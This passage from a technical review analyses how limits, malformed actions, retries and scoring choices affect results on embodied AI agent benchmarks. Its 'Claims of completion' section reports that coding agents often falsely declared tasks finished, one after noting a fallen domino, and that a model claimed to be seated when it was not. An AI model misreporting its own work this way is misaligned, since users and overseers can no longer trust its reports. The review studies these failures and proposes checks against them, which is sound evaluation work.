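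The gap between the agents is much clearer. Codex succeeded in 56.9% of its 325 real attempts and Claude Code in 39.4%, a difference of more than four standard errors. Claude Code had been slightly ahead on the simulated versions of the same tasks. On the real arm, the choice of agent mattered more than whether it wrote programs, although in simulation the interface had mattered more than which of these two agents used it.

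Codex also led by 18 points when both agents had to send one action per reply, so its lead doesn't seem to come from its habit of sending one action at a time, which would let it notice errors sooner. Reply speed may explain the gap, because the fixed eight-second delay did not apply on the real robot. Bai and colleagues don't report reply times for these attempts, so the reason is still unknown.

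### Claims of completion

An agent in RUIBench has to judge whether it has finished the task, and both agents often judged wrongly. In simulation, Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming it had completed the task, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own. These false claims made up 26.0% of all Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's.

Many of these failures were visible in the last images the agent received before its claim. Bai and colleagues showed those images to GPT-6 Astra in a fresh conversation and asked whether the task was complete. It rejected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and accepted at least 95% of each agent's true claims. The test left out seven tasks, mainly those whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, and the agents' errors there may be more excusable.

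Codex runs on the same model as this judge, so poor image recognition is unlikely to explain its errors. In one attempt, Codex noted that a domino had fallen over and still declared the task complete. It made 92.1% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, compared with 69.7% for Claude Code. A fresh request to judge the final images before the harness accepts a claim might catch many of these errors.

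The share of failures that end in a false claim can mislead when testers compare interfaces. In the experiment that separated replies from feedback, Claude Code made 27 false claims with single actions and 19 with programs, but their share of failures rose from 71.1% to 86.4% because other failures, such as running out of time, fell even faster. An interface that keeps agents within the limits will tend to look worse on this measure, so the number of false claims per attempt is a better basis for comparison.

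The same problem affects a remedy that Bai and colleagues tried with named skills. They added an automatic check after each grasp and placement. At first the check only reported failures to the agent; later it also retried the action. In 60 attempts per condition, the share of failures that ended in a false claim fell from 87.5% (14 of 16) without checks to 81.2% (13 of 16) with reports and 75.0% (15 of 20) with retries. The share was lowest with retries only because there were more failures in total. Only two of the 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp.

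## Embodied Agent Arena: which limit ends an attempt

RUIBench varied the commands but gave every interface the same limits. Embodied Agent Arena, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps each source's own commands and helper functions, and its limits also differ between sources. Of its 1,000 cases, 832 come from 32 existing sources and 168 from GeoProbe, a new set of geometry questions.

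In about two thirds of the cases, the model answers questions about fixed images or video, such as how far a camera has moved. In the other 340, it acts in an environment. Of these, 157 are planning tasks, including household chores and science experiments, and 183 are manipulation tasks with simulated robots. One manipulation task has a continuous score and doesn't count towards the success rate.

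The minimal harness adds no perception or checking tools. The model acts by writing code, and one decision round can contain many actions. Ten models attempted each planning and manipulation task once.

| Model | Planning (157 tasks) | Manipulation (182 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
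| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.1% | 11.0% |

Claude Fable 5.1's manipulation score includes nine tasks with missing records, which count as failures. Without them it would be 26.0%.

### How an attempt ends

An attempt ends when the model stops, the environment reaches an end state, the attempt reaches a limit, or a fault in the software or the model provider's service interrupts it. For example, in ScienceWorld, a text-based set of science experiments, Gemini 4 had reached a score of 83 in a test of electrical conductivity when a terminal failure ended the attempt and took the score to −100.

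Huang and colleagues list no invalid-action limit. After a code error, the model can try again if it has rounds and tokens left, so errors count towards those limits.

As in RUIBench, the score doesn't depend on the model's claims. HumanCLAW, the test with a simulated human body, seems to be a partial exception. In one attempt, Qwen3.5-27B got to zero distance from a plant but failed when its budget ran out because it never sent a stop command.

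The limits for the planning sources were:

| Source | Tasks | Decision rounds | Tokens | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED and ALFWorld | 40 | 8 | 320,000 | 120 | 20 min |
| ScienceWorld | 73 | 8 | 320,000 | 100 | 20 min |
| DiscoveryWorld (scientific investigations) | 10 | 8 | 320,000 | 100 | 20 min |
| VirtualHome (household routines) | 21 | 8 | 320,000 | 16 | 20 min |
| HumanCLAW | 13 | 101 | 2,000,000 | 100 | 180 min |

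HumanCLAW needs more rounds because its commands produce short movements. In the ALFRED tasks, a model has to average 15 steps per round to use all 120. A model that put one action in each program, as Codex typically did in RUIBench, could take only eight steps. The round limit therefore favors models that write long programs, whether or not they plan better.

### Different limits in different attempts

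Huang and colleagues describe several attempts in enough detail to identify the binding limit:

| Attempt | What ran out | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, finding an animal in ScienceWorld | 8 decision rounds | 89 of 100 steps, 80% of the tokens |
| Gemini 4, finding a plant in HumanCLAW | 2,000,000 tokens | 28 rounds, 28 steps |
| Gemini 4, packing a toolbox in BEHAVIOR-1K | 640,000 tokens | 142.5 of 180 minutes |
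| Claude Opus 5.5, five robot-arm goals in CALVIN | 40 decision rounds | over 100 of 120 minutes |

The harness blocked Gemini 4's next round with the toolbox after 603,393 tokens, slightly below the token ceiling, so more time would not have let it continue.

The eight-round limit ended DeepSeek's attempt in ScienceWorld because DeepSeek used its rounds poorly. It spent three of them on inspection without taking a step, and searched for the literal word "animal". Claude Opus 5.5 had the same limit, but recognised a blue jay's egg as an animal and finished in 14 steps, using 25,000 tokens compared with DeepSeek's 63,000.

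In the plant search, 99.5% of Gemini 4's tokens were input, mostly instructions and history that it reprocessed for each decision. As the history grows, each round tends to use more tokens. Gemini 4 averaged about 9,300 tokens per round in a 17-round search for a chair and 26,700 in the 73-round search for a plant. At the higher rate, it would use two million tokens in about 75 rounds, so a long search would run out of tokens before reaching the 101-round limit.

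Whether a limit counts rounds or seconds can also decide which model passes. DeepSeek needed more rounds than Gemini 4 to complete the same chair search (65), but it finished in 406 seconds, while Gemini 4 took 437. Only Gemini 4 would have succeeded under a 20-round limit, and only DeepSeek under a 420-second limit.

Token limits affect scores even on questions about video. In 20 runs on four hard questions about direction, Gemini 4 gave six correct answers and four wrong ones, and reached the token limit without answering in the other ten. It scored 30%, although 60% of the answers it gave were correct.

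### When a larger allowance might help

Knowing which limit ended an attempt doesn't show that raising it would have led to success. In an ALFWorld task, Gemini 4 met one of three conditions by step 16 and made no further progress before the 120-step limit, so another hundred steps would probably have achieved little.

An archaeology task in DiscoveryWorld looks different. The model has to excavate three sites, date the finds and put a flag at the oldest site. Six models succeeded, and the round in which each finished shows how many would have passed under lower limits:

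| Decision rounds allowed | Models that would have succeeded |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 |

These counts rest on the assumption that a lower limit would not change how the models behave. Two models finished in the last permitted round, so a ninth or tenth round might have let more finish, though one task can't establish how often extra rounds would help.

All eleven of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts in ALFRED and ALFWorld used up a budget, so a larger budget could raise its score of 29 out of 40 on those tasks. Its nine failed attempts in ScienceWorld ended in a scored failure, so a larger budget would not have continued them.

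None of the ten models completed any of HumanCLAW's eight sitting tasks, even though its limits were the most generous among the planning sources. In one attempt, Gemini 4 issued the command to sit in round 43, then claimed to be seated and stopped in round 44, with 57 rounds left. The scorer found that the body was not sitting properly.

These long attempts also account for most of the tokens spent on failure. HumanCLAW supplies 13 of the 157 planning tasks but 81.7% of the tokens that GPT-6 Astra spent on failed planning attempts. Failures account for 55.5% of the model's planning tokens with HumanCLAW included and 19.4% without it. A reader who saw only the 55.5% might conclude that GPT-6 Astra wastes tokens on planning in general.

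*WorldLeague* (2026), a test of how models act in physical environments, shows that the usual reason for stopping differs between models. It ran 60 episodes with each model, 480 in all. Models declared the task complete in 279 episodes, of which 41 succeeded. The other 201 episodes reached the interaction budget without succeeding, although 31 of them earned partial credit. Astra and Sol each exhausted the budget in 43 episodes. When Gemini declared a task complete without having succeeded, it had typically used only 19% of its budget, so a larger budget would not have helped in those episodes.

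To make such comparisons possible, *AGIBenchmark* separately labels attempts that run out of model requests, output tokens, tool calls or time. It also reruns an attempt once if a server fault ended it. Huang and colleagues count provider faults as failures, including two of Qwen3.8-Max's sitting attempts.

### Sixteen, twenty or forty rounds in CALVIN

Some models in Embodied Agent Arena had higher limits than others on the same tasks. In CALVIN, a robot arm must complete five goals in order, such as retrieving a block, stacking it and operating a light. The first seven models had 640,000 tokens and 60 minutes per attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 was limited to 16 decision rounds and the other six to 20. Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek and Gemini 4 had 1.28 million tokens, 120 minutes and 40 rounds, and they also received a camera image automatically in every round.

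| Model | Round limit | Rounds used in ten attempts | Rounds with errors | Rounds with syntax errors | Average goals out of five | Full sequences out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 188 | 3 | 1 | 3.1 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 20 | 193 | 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 | 160 | 36 | 34 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 20 | 200 | 103 | 95 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 200 | 14 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
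| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 99 | 20 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20 | 192 | 22 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 378 | 27 | 20 | 2.4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40 | 388 | 84 | 63 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40 | 266 | 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 4 |

Claude Fable 5.1, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.8 Flash used every permitted round in every attempt. Most of the other models came close to their limits.

DeepSeek's only success took 37 rounds, so the attempt would have failed under the limit that applied to the first seven models. In round 27, DeepSeek was still trying to retrieve a block it had apparently lost hold of. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the same sequence in 18 rounds, which would fit within a limit of 20 but not within Claude Fable 5.1's 16. Huang and colleagues don't give round counts for Gemini 4's four successes, so it is unclear how many would have fit within a limit of 20.

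GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that it would have succeeded more often with a higher limit. Across its seven failures, it used at least 128 of the 140 available rounds. The published averages also imply that it had reached the fourth goal in two to four of those failures. On average, it completed almost as many goals as Gemini 4, which had twice as many rounds. GPT-6 Astra might therefore have led on CALVIN under equal limits, but only a rerun could show that.

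The effect on the overall manipulation ranking is much smaller, because only ten of the 182 tasks come from CALVIN. Leaving CALVIN out doesn't change the order of the ten models. GPT-6 Astra had 76 successes overall and failed seven of the ten CALVIN sequences. Completing five of those seven would have put it ahead of Gemini 4 (80), but completing all seven would have raised its total only to 83, still behind Claude Opus 5.5 (87).

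Huang and colleagues disclose the different limits in an appendix and correctly treat them as part of each tested configuration. In the main results, however, they present the CALVIN scores as a comparison between models, so a reader who reads only the main tables would attribute Gemini 4's lead to the model alone.

The same nominal budget can limit different systems in different ways. *γ-Scape* converts a budget of B seconds into 30B control actions for two of its agent systems, so time spent waiting for the model doesn't count against the budget. For a third system, OWMM, it counts seconds of execution, again excluding the model's thinking time, but also allows at most 20 model turns. An OWMM agent can therefore run out of turns with most of its execution time left.

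Limits also make studies harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra completed none of the arena's ten tasks from RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Si and colleagues' programming agent, run with the same model, succeeded in 86.7% of short RoboCasa365 tasks and 39.4% of multi-stage ones. However, it had 40 or 100 rounds, compared with the arena's 24. It also had a learned movement skill, and its success rates fell to 65.6% and 20.0% without it.

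At those lower rates, an agent would fail all ten of the arena's tasks less than 1% of the time, so the missing skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The lower round limit may explain some of it, but the studies also used different tasks and helper functions.

### Rounds lost to syntax errors

Qwen3.8-Max had execution errors in 103 of its 200 CALVIN rounds, and 95 of those were syntax errors. A program with a syntax error can't start, so the robot does nothing and the model gets no new information about the scene. Other errors can occur partway through a program, after some actions have taken effect.

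Qwen3.8-Max therefore averaged fewer than ten error-free rounds per attempt, out of a nominal 20. Treating its failures as evidence of poor physical reasoning would ignore how few chances it had to act.

The same error rate can lower one model's chance of finishing more than another's when their round limits differ. Claude Fable 5.1 had errors in 23% of its rounds and DeepSeek in 22%, which left about 12 error-free rounds per attempt for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 30 for DeepSeek. An error rate that leaves ample room to recover under a limit of 40 rounds can therefore make a five-goal sequence very hard to finish under a limit of 16.

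The problem occurs in HumanCLAW as well as CALVIN. In one of Qwen3.8-Max's attempts to sit on a couch, 20 of 35 rounds ended in syntax errors. The attempt used 555,000 tokens but only 13 steps. Faulty programs use tokens much as working ones do, so they can bring an attempt closer to two limits at once.

### After the code runs again

Fixing syntax errors rarely led to success in CALVIN, although these errors are a serious obstacle for some models. Of the 100 attempts, 65 contained an execution error. In 62 of those, the model later ran a program without an error, but only three of these 62 attempts completed all five goals.

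Most attempts without errors also failed. Huang and colleagues had a full record of progress for 30 such attempts, and 24 of them failed. Of those 24, 11 completed no goals and 13 completed between one and four.

All six error-free successes came from GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. GPT-6 Sol had seven error-free attempts and completed none. It made three errors in 193 rounds, so better code would have made almost no difference to its score. By contrast, it is unclear how well Qwen3.8-Max would control the arm if its programs ran.

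These counts don't separate poor control from a shortage of rounds. A model that repairs its code in round 15 of 20 may know what to do and still run out of rounds. The three models with 40 rounds provide a partial check. They completed two of their 23 attempts with errors, while the other models completed one of 42. Recovery was still rare with twice as many rounds, though the comparison involves different models and very few successes.

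Recovery was much more common in the planning tasks:

| Model | Success in planning attempts with a code error | Success in its other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 of 105 (46%) | 28 of 52 (54%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 28 (57%) | 94 of 129 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 25 (24%) | 94 of 132 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9 of 50 (18%) | 40 of 107 (37%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2 of 44 (5%) | 28 of 113 (25%) |

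Claude Opus 5.5 made errors in two thirds of its planning attempts but succeeded almost as often in those attempts as in the rest. In the archaeology task, its first two programs failed before the agent took any action, but Claude still finished in round seven. DeepSeek scored half the available points in the same task by round five, but its last three rounds failed because of code errors.

Across all ten models, 28% of planning attempts with an error ended in success, compared with 5% in CALVIN. A CALVIN attempt succeeds only if the agent completes five physical goals in a row, and a dropped block can undo earlier work. Many planning tasks need only a few correct commands once the program runs. Success after an error therefore depends at least as much on the difficulty of the remaining task as on the ability to repair code.

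The table can't show how much harm the errors caused, because models probably make more errors on tasks they find difficult. Testers could measure the harm by repeating the same attempts but returning faulty programs to the model without deducting rounds or tokens.

### Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 change places

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 in manipulation by 87 successes to 80. The 182 tasks come from 13 sources of very unequal size, and 50 of them are from RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots. Claude Opus 5.5 leads by 23 to 14 on RoboTwin. Gemini 4 leads by 66 to 64 on the other 132 tasks.

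When Huang and colleagues recalculated the scores from the same attempts and outcomes but gave each source equal weight, Gemini 4 moved ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, 47.4% to 44.5%.

Equal weighting prevents one large source from deciding the result, but it makes each success in a small source count for more. A success in robosuite, which has five tasks, adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall score, while a success in RoboTwin adds 0.15.

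Neither ranking is secure. Each model attempted each task only once, and both leads are smaller than one standard error if the attempts are treated as independent. Three of Claude Opus 5.5's failures ended in a software exception, two of them in RLBench, which contributes ten tasks. If all three had succeeded, Gemini 4's lead under equal weighting would have been 1.2 points instead of 2.9.

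## Scoring methods that separate a malformed action from a wrong one

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. In 70 of them, all its actions are valid, and it succeeds in 35 of those. In the other 30, the harness stops it because of invalid output. Its success rate is 35% over all attempts, or 50% over the attempts that stayed valid. Embodied Agent Arena uses the first rate, so an attempt that Qwen3.8-Max lost to syntax errors counts as an ordinary failure.

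If the agent never produced invalid output, its success rate would depend on how the 30 stopped attempts turned out, which neither figure measures. The rate would be 35% if all 30 failed and 65% if all 30 succeeded. It would be 50% only if they succeeded as often as the other attempts. Testers have tried several ways to narrow this range.

### Sorting errors by stage

An early method sorts errors by where a plan fails. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 language models on household tasks in two simulators. It divided the work into four jobs: turning the instruction into a formal goal, splitting the goal into subgoals, listing the actions, and predicting what each action requires and changes. Each model did one job at a time while existing data or software supplied the rest, so a misread instruction could not cause a bad list of actions.

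The testers then checked each list twice, first for whether the simulator could carry it out and then for whether the result met the goal. They also labelled errors by type: an invented object is a hallucination, trying to take food from a closed fridge is a missing step, and an action towards a goal that has already been met is an additional step. Li and colleagues put errors that made a plan infeasible at 45.2%, including 19.5% for missing steps, which a more tolerant parser would not fix, and 14.2% for additional ones.

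Longer lists lowered scores on the first check, while environments with more kinds of objects and states lowered scores on the second. A single success rate would not have distinguished these two effects.

The main weakness is that the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator ran any of it. An agent that acts one step at a time might find the fridge closed and open it, so counting the steps missing from a written plan may overstate how often such an agent would fail.

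In *V-ICAL Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) classified the errors made by agents that act one step at a time. The agents watch short demonstration videos and then attempt 342 tasks in 37 simple environments, such as mazes, Atari games and a cart that balances a pole. A separate language model read the recordings of three agents and, for each poor result, identified which of four stages was the first to go seriously wrong.

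| Agent | Learning the rules | Reading the situation | Planning | Submitting the action | No serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 10.8% | 27.6% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2.7% | 24.1% | 40.9% | 1.8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 14.4% | 44.6% | 24.3% | 0.7% | 15.9% |

People who checked 333 recordings without seeing the labels agreed with 95.0% of the auditor's decisions. But the sorting rule undercounts errors in submitting the action, because it assigns a failure to that stage only if the first three were sound. If an agent misjudges where it is and then submits a different move from the one it chose, only the misjudgment is counted. The auditor was a Seed model, like the highest-scoring agent, though its instructions did not name the agent it was judging.

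Some errors don't clearly belong to any stage. V-ICAL requires a model to give its action on the first line of a reply, before any visible reasoning, and its reasoning may then lead to a different one. Qwen3.5-27B named two different actions in 54 of its replies. If the harness carries out the first, the action is valid but may be wrong, partly because of the required order.

### Validity as a ceiling

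A study can also measure validity and correctness separately and compare them. In *ROSE*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) showed nine models grids of almost identical pictures with a few odd ones. The models had to count the odd pictures or "click" on them by giving their rows and columns, sometimes only within part of the grid. This is not an embodied test, because nothing moves and each question gets one reply, but the clicks resemble robot commands in that the program can't use a badly written one.

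An answer is valid if it follows the required grammar, and it passes if it is also exactly right. The share of valid answers is therefore a ceiling on the pass rate. A model just below its ceiling loses mostly to invalid output, and a model far below it mostly gives valid answers that are wrong. The last two columns here follow from the first two:

| Model | Valid | Passed | Passed, as a share of valid | Possible pass rate if every answer were valid |
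|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 92.2% | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.4% | 79.4% | 85% | 79% to 86% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 99.9% | 50.3% | 50% | 50% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 99.5% | 33.8% | 34% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.7% | 24.3% | 39% | 24% to 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 23.7% | 39% | 24% to 62% |
| GLM-4.6V | 98.8% | 20.7% | 21% | 21% to 22% |

By this method, better formatting would barely help the GLM models and Qwen3.6-Plus. The GLM models' failed clicks most often landed outside the permitted region. It is unclear how much better formatting would help the Claude models. Wang and colleagues classed 57% and 55% of those models' failed clicks as protocol errors or invalid output, and the range of possible pass rates is 37 to 39 points wide.

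The ranking depends on whether invalid answers count. Claude Opus 4.8 trails GLM-5V-Turbo by almost ten points on all answers but leads it by about five on valid ones. That lead is hard to interpret because GLM-5V-Turbo answered nearly all the questions validly and Claude answered less than two thirds of them validly, so the two scores cover different questions. Scoring both models only on the questions that Claude answered validly would be fairer, and the testers could do this with their existing records.

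The category of invalid clicks also includes coordinates outside the grid and replies in which the model submits a total that doesn't match its own clicks. Some of these errors are probably failures of perception or counting rather than formatting. For example, a model that clicks on row 11 of a ten-row grid may have misread the picture.

The testers also turned reasoning off where they could and gave no second chance after a malformed answer. The human participant, who scored 98.8%, clicked on a web page and never had to write the required format, so the format may explain some of the gap between that score and Claude's.

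### Asking again

The ceiling shows how many answers a model lost to invalid output but not what those answers would have been. Asking the model again can recover some of them. In V-ICAL, a model that gives a missing, malformed or unlisted action is told that the action is invalid and reminded of the format. If the model uses up its chances, the run ends, but it keeps the points it has earned for progress.

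Fan and colleagues give two versions of how many chances there are. In one place they allow up to three retries, which makes four replies, and in another they end the run after three invalid replies. The difference matters for a careless model. If each reply is invalid with probability q, independently of the others, and the model has r chances per action, the probability of losing at least one action in a run of n actions is

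P(lost action) = 1 − (1 − qʳ)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being malformed (q = 0.2) and a run takes 30 actions (n = 30), an agent with one chance per action would lose 99.9% of its runs. With three chances per action it would lose 21%, and with four it would lose 5%. Models that repeat the same mistake would gain less from extra chances.

The number of chances made no difference for the four leading agents, because none of their 624 failed runs, out of 1,368, ended because of an invalid action. The agent died or otherwise failed inside the environment in 506 of them and ran out of steps in the other 118.

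MiMo-v2.5, a weaker model, needed at least one retry in 231 of its 342 runs. A harness that stopped at the first invalid reply would have ended about two thirds of its runs early, and a tester might have blamed the format for the model's low score. With retries, the model still scored only 20.4 out of 100, compared with 14.0 for random moves, so its main problem was how it played, which a validity ceiling could not have shown.

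*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder rule in a test of 870 household tasks. The model chooses skills such as navigating, picking up and cleaning, and the same fixed program carries them out for every model. If a reply is malformed, the harness prompts the model again, up to three times. If the reply is still unreadable, the model loses one call from its budget, which is 24 to 48 calls in most tasks, and the attempt continues.

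Format errors appeared in 1.8% to 2.8% of failed attempts across the ten models. Ten people who did the same tasks through a similar interface had almost the same rate, with unreadable input in two of their 78 failures. But people failed in under 5% of attempts, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, failed in 58%. The models' failures came from stopping too early or using up the budget, so invalid output explains almost none of the gap between models and people.

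Retries hide how often a model gets the format wrong at first. The low figures from Wei and colleagues may count only replies that stayed unreadable after every request, in which case first replies could be malformed considerably more often. The reminder also helps the model, especially late in a long conversation, so the score applies to an agent that is corrected after each format error. On a physical robot, each extra request also takes time. Testers who allow retries should therefore report how many each model used.

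The retry rule in this test covers replies the harness can't read, but not skills the program refuses. After a refusal, the model gets the same text as after a success, stating only that the call has finished, so it has to judge the outcome from the images. About a third of failed attempts contained at least three identical calls in a row. When the testers told models whether each action had worked, such repetition still occurred in 22% to 26% of failed attempts. The uninformative message therefore seems to cause some of the repetition, but not most of it.

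The same information raised success rates by 6.8 to 12.4 points, at least three times the gain from telling the models the true state of every visible object. A similar signal helped in *UniETP*.

Wei and colleagues also tried a rule that blocks the third identical call in a row and prompts the model for a different one. With Qwen3.8-27B, it lowered the share of attempts with such repetition by 17.6 points, but in one of the two simulators success rose only from 21.6% to 23.4%. Unlike a format retry, this rule overrides a valid choice, so the score reflects both the model and the rule.

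### Replacing a run

Sometimes it is best to discard the whole run after a fault. *γ-Scape* replaces a run if the simulator, the camera images or the scoring program fails.

In *γ-Scape*, an action outside the permitted range or the joint limits counts as a failure, but the agent keeps its progress points. This corrects the earlier account, which said that such an action voids the run. The benchmark therefore does not inflate an agent's score by discarding the agent's invalid actions. Running out of budget also counts as a failure.

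The distinction matters because a simulator crash usually reveals nothing about the agent, while an invalid action does. Suppose a tester replaced both. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs and spoils a share f with invalid output, its reported success rate becomes

p / (1 − f)

For the agent with 100 attempts, this is 0.35 / 0.70, or 50%. Replacement gives the same figure as counting only valid attempts, but the final table would show a full set of runs, with no sign that the tester had discarded 30 in every 100.

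Taking the best of several runs can widen the difference. *γ-Scape* reports the best of three valid runs for each task. If the runs were independent and every task equally hard, an agent with a true success rate of 35% would score 73%, and one with a rate of 50% would score 88%. Because taking the best of three raises scores, the leading system's 21.8% is not comparable with a score from single attempts.

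It can be hard to decide whether to blame a failure on the agent or on a technical fault. In two runs in *γ-Scape*, the robot tipped until its wheels lost support. The testers counted both as failures, which seems right because the agent had chosen the movements. But an agent could also cause what looks like a technical fault, for example by crashing the physics program with a violent collision. Replacing such runs instead of counting them as failures would favour reckless agents.

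The length of a conversation raises the same difficulty. In V-ICAL, 247 of Qwen3-VL-235B's 342 runs ended because the history exceeded its online service's 131,000-token limit. Fan and colleagues call this an infrastructure-level limitation but still score the runs, with credit for progress. The model's overall score was 12.3, lower than the score for random moves. This result matters to someone who wants to use that service, but it's weak evidence of how well the model would play with a higher token limit.

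Even purely technical faults can introduce a small bias. A longer run is more likely to be interrupted by a server failure, so the runs that finish tend to be shorter. Repeating the interrupted task instead of dropping it at least preserves its weight in the final score. Publishing the number of replaced runs for each system would show whether the faults were evenly spread.

### The same question in another form

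A different approach keeps the task fixed and changes the form of the answer, much as RUIBench did with robot commands. In one part of ROSE, the model saw the same picture twice, with the same marked-off region and odd items. It had to say how many odd items there were one time and click on them the other.

| Model | Correct counts | Correct clicks | Correct clicks where the count was right |
|---|---|---|---|
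| Qwen3.6-Plus | 63.2% | 39.5% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 93.6% | 95.8% |

The change of form lowered Qwen3.6-Plus's score by 24 points and GPT-5.5's by only three. Qwen3.6-Plus gave valid answers 99.9% of the time in the main test, so formatting errors can hardly explain its loss. The most striking failures came from regions with nothing odd in them, where Qwen3.6-Plus often gave the correct count of zero but also correctly clicked on nothing in only 18.3% of those cases. A count of invalid actions would not detect this problem.

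The comparison still changes more than the form of the answer, because clicking requires more information than counting. A model can miss one odd picture, mistake an ordinary one for odd, and still get the right total. Wang and colleagues measured part of this difference by asking for clicks on every odd picture in the whole grid. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 80.3% when counting the odd pictures. Its score fell 13 points to 67.1% when it had to click on them, and another 29 points to 37.7% when it had to click only inside a marked region.

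Wei and colleagues tested two ways for a model to identify an object. In one, the model names a category, such as "mug", and the program finds a suitable object. In the other, the model has to point at the object in an image. Switching from naming to pointing lowered GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 42.1% to 36.6% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 7.9% to 2.1%. The drops were almost equal in percentage points, but Astra kept 87% of its original success rate and Qwen3.5-9B only 27%.

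These losses don't measure pointing alone, because the second mode also removes a command that searches for an object by name and triples the budget to compensate. On a fixed set of images, Qwen3.5-9B pointed correctly 73.4% of the time and Astra 88.0%, so finding the objects may account for much of the difference.

A cleaner test would have the agent give the same information in two notations, such as coordinates in JSON and in plain words. Si and colleagues came close when they compared tool calls with programs, but a program could also do more in each decision round. In embodied tests, changing the format usually also changes how much the agent can do or has to know.

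### Choosing the denominator

The 50% success rate among valid attempts would be a good estimate of ability if invalid output struck at random. It often doesn't. Suppose half of the agent's 100 attempts were at easy tasks and half at hard ones:

| Tasks | Attempts | Ended by invalid output | Valid attempts | Successes | Success among valid attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 5 | 45 | 30 | 67% |
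| Hard | 50 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 | 35 | 50% |

Easy tasks make up half of all attempts but 45 of the 70 valid ones, which raises the combined rate. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 43%. This is a better estimate, but it still assumes that the stopped attempts within each group were no harder than the rest.

Harder tasks are likely to produce more invalid output because they tend to take longer. If 2% of replies are invalid and the first invalid reply ends the attempt, 90% of attempts that need five replies stay valid, but only 55% of those that need thirty do. An agent that has lost track of the situation may also be more likely to name an object that isn't there.

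The bias can also run in the other direction. Qwen3-VL-235B finished only 95 runs of V-ICAL within its token limit, and these must have been mostly short ones. A short run in these games can end in success or death. Among the four leading agents, early deaths were more common (37% of runs) than early successes (27%). If Qwen3-VL-235B passed 5% of its 342 runs, it passed about 17, which is at most 18% of the runs it finished. The runs that exceeded the limit might have had a higher or lower pass rate.

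For a company tied to one interface, the right success rate is the one calculated over all attempts, including malformed ones. For a researcher comparing how well models plan, that rate can mislead, and so can one that leaves out malformed attempts. VIGIL excludes the models most affected by malformed actions, which leaves their ability unknown.

In a simulator, testers can often measure how many stopped attempts could succeed after a correction, instead of estimating it. They can save the state when an attempt stops, ask the agent for the faulty reply again or repair its format, and let the agent continue. If nine of the 30 stopped attempts then succeeded, the agent's success rate would rise from 35% to 44%. The tester would need to publish both figures, because the higher one includes the help the agent received.
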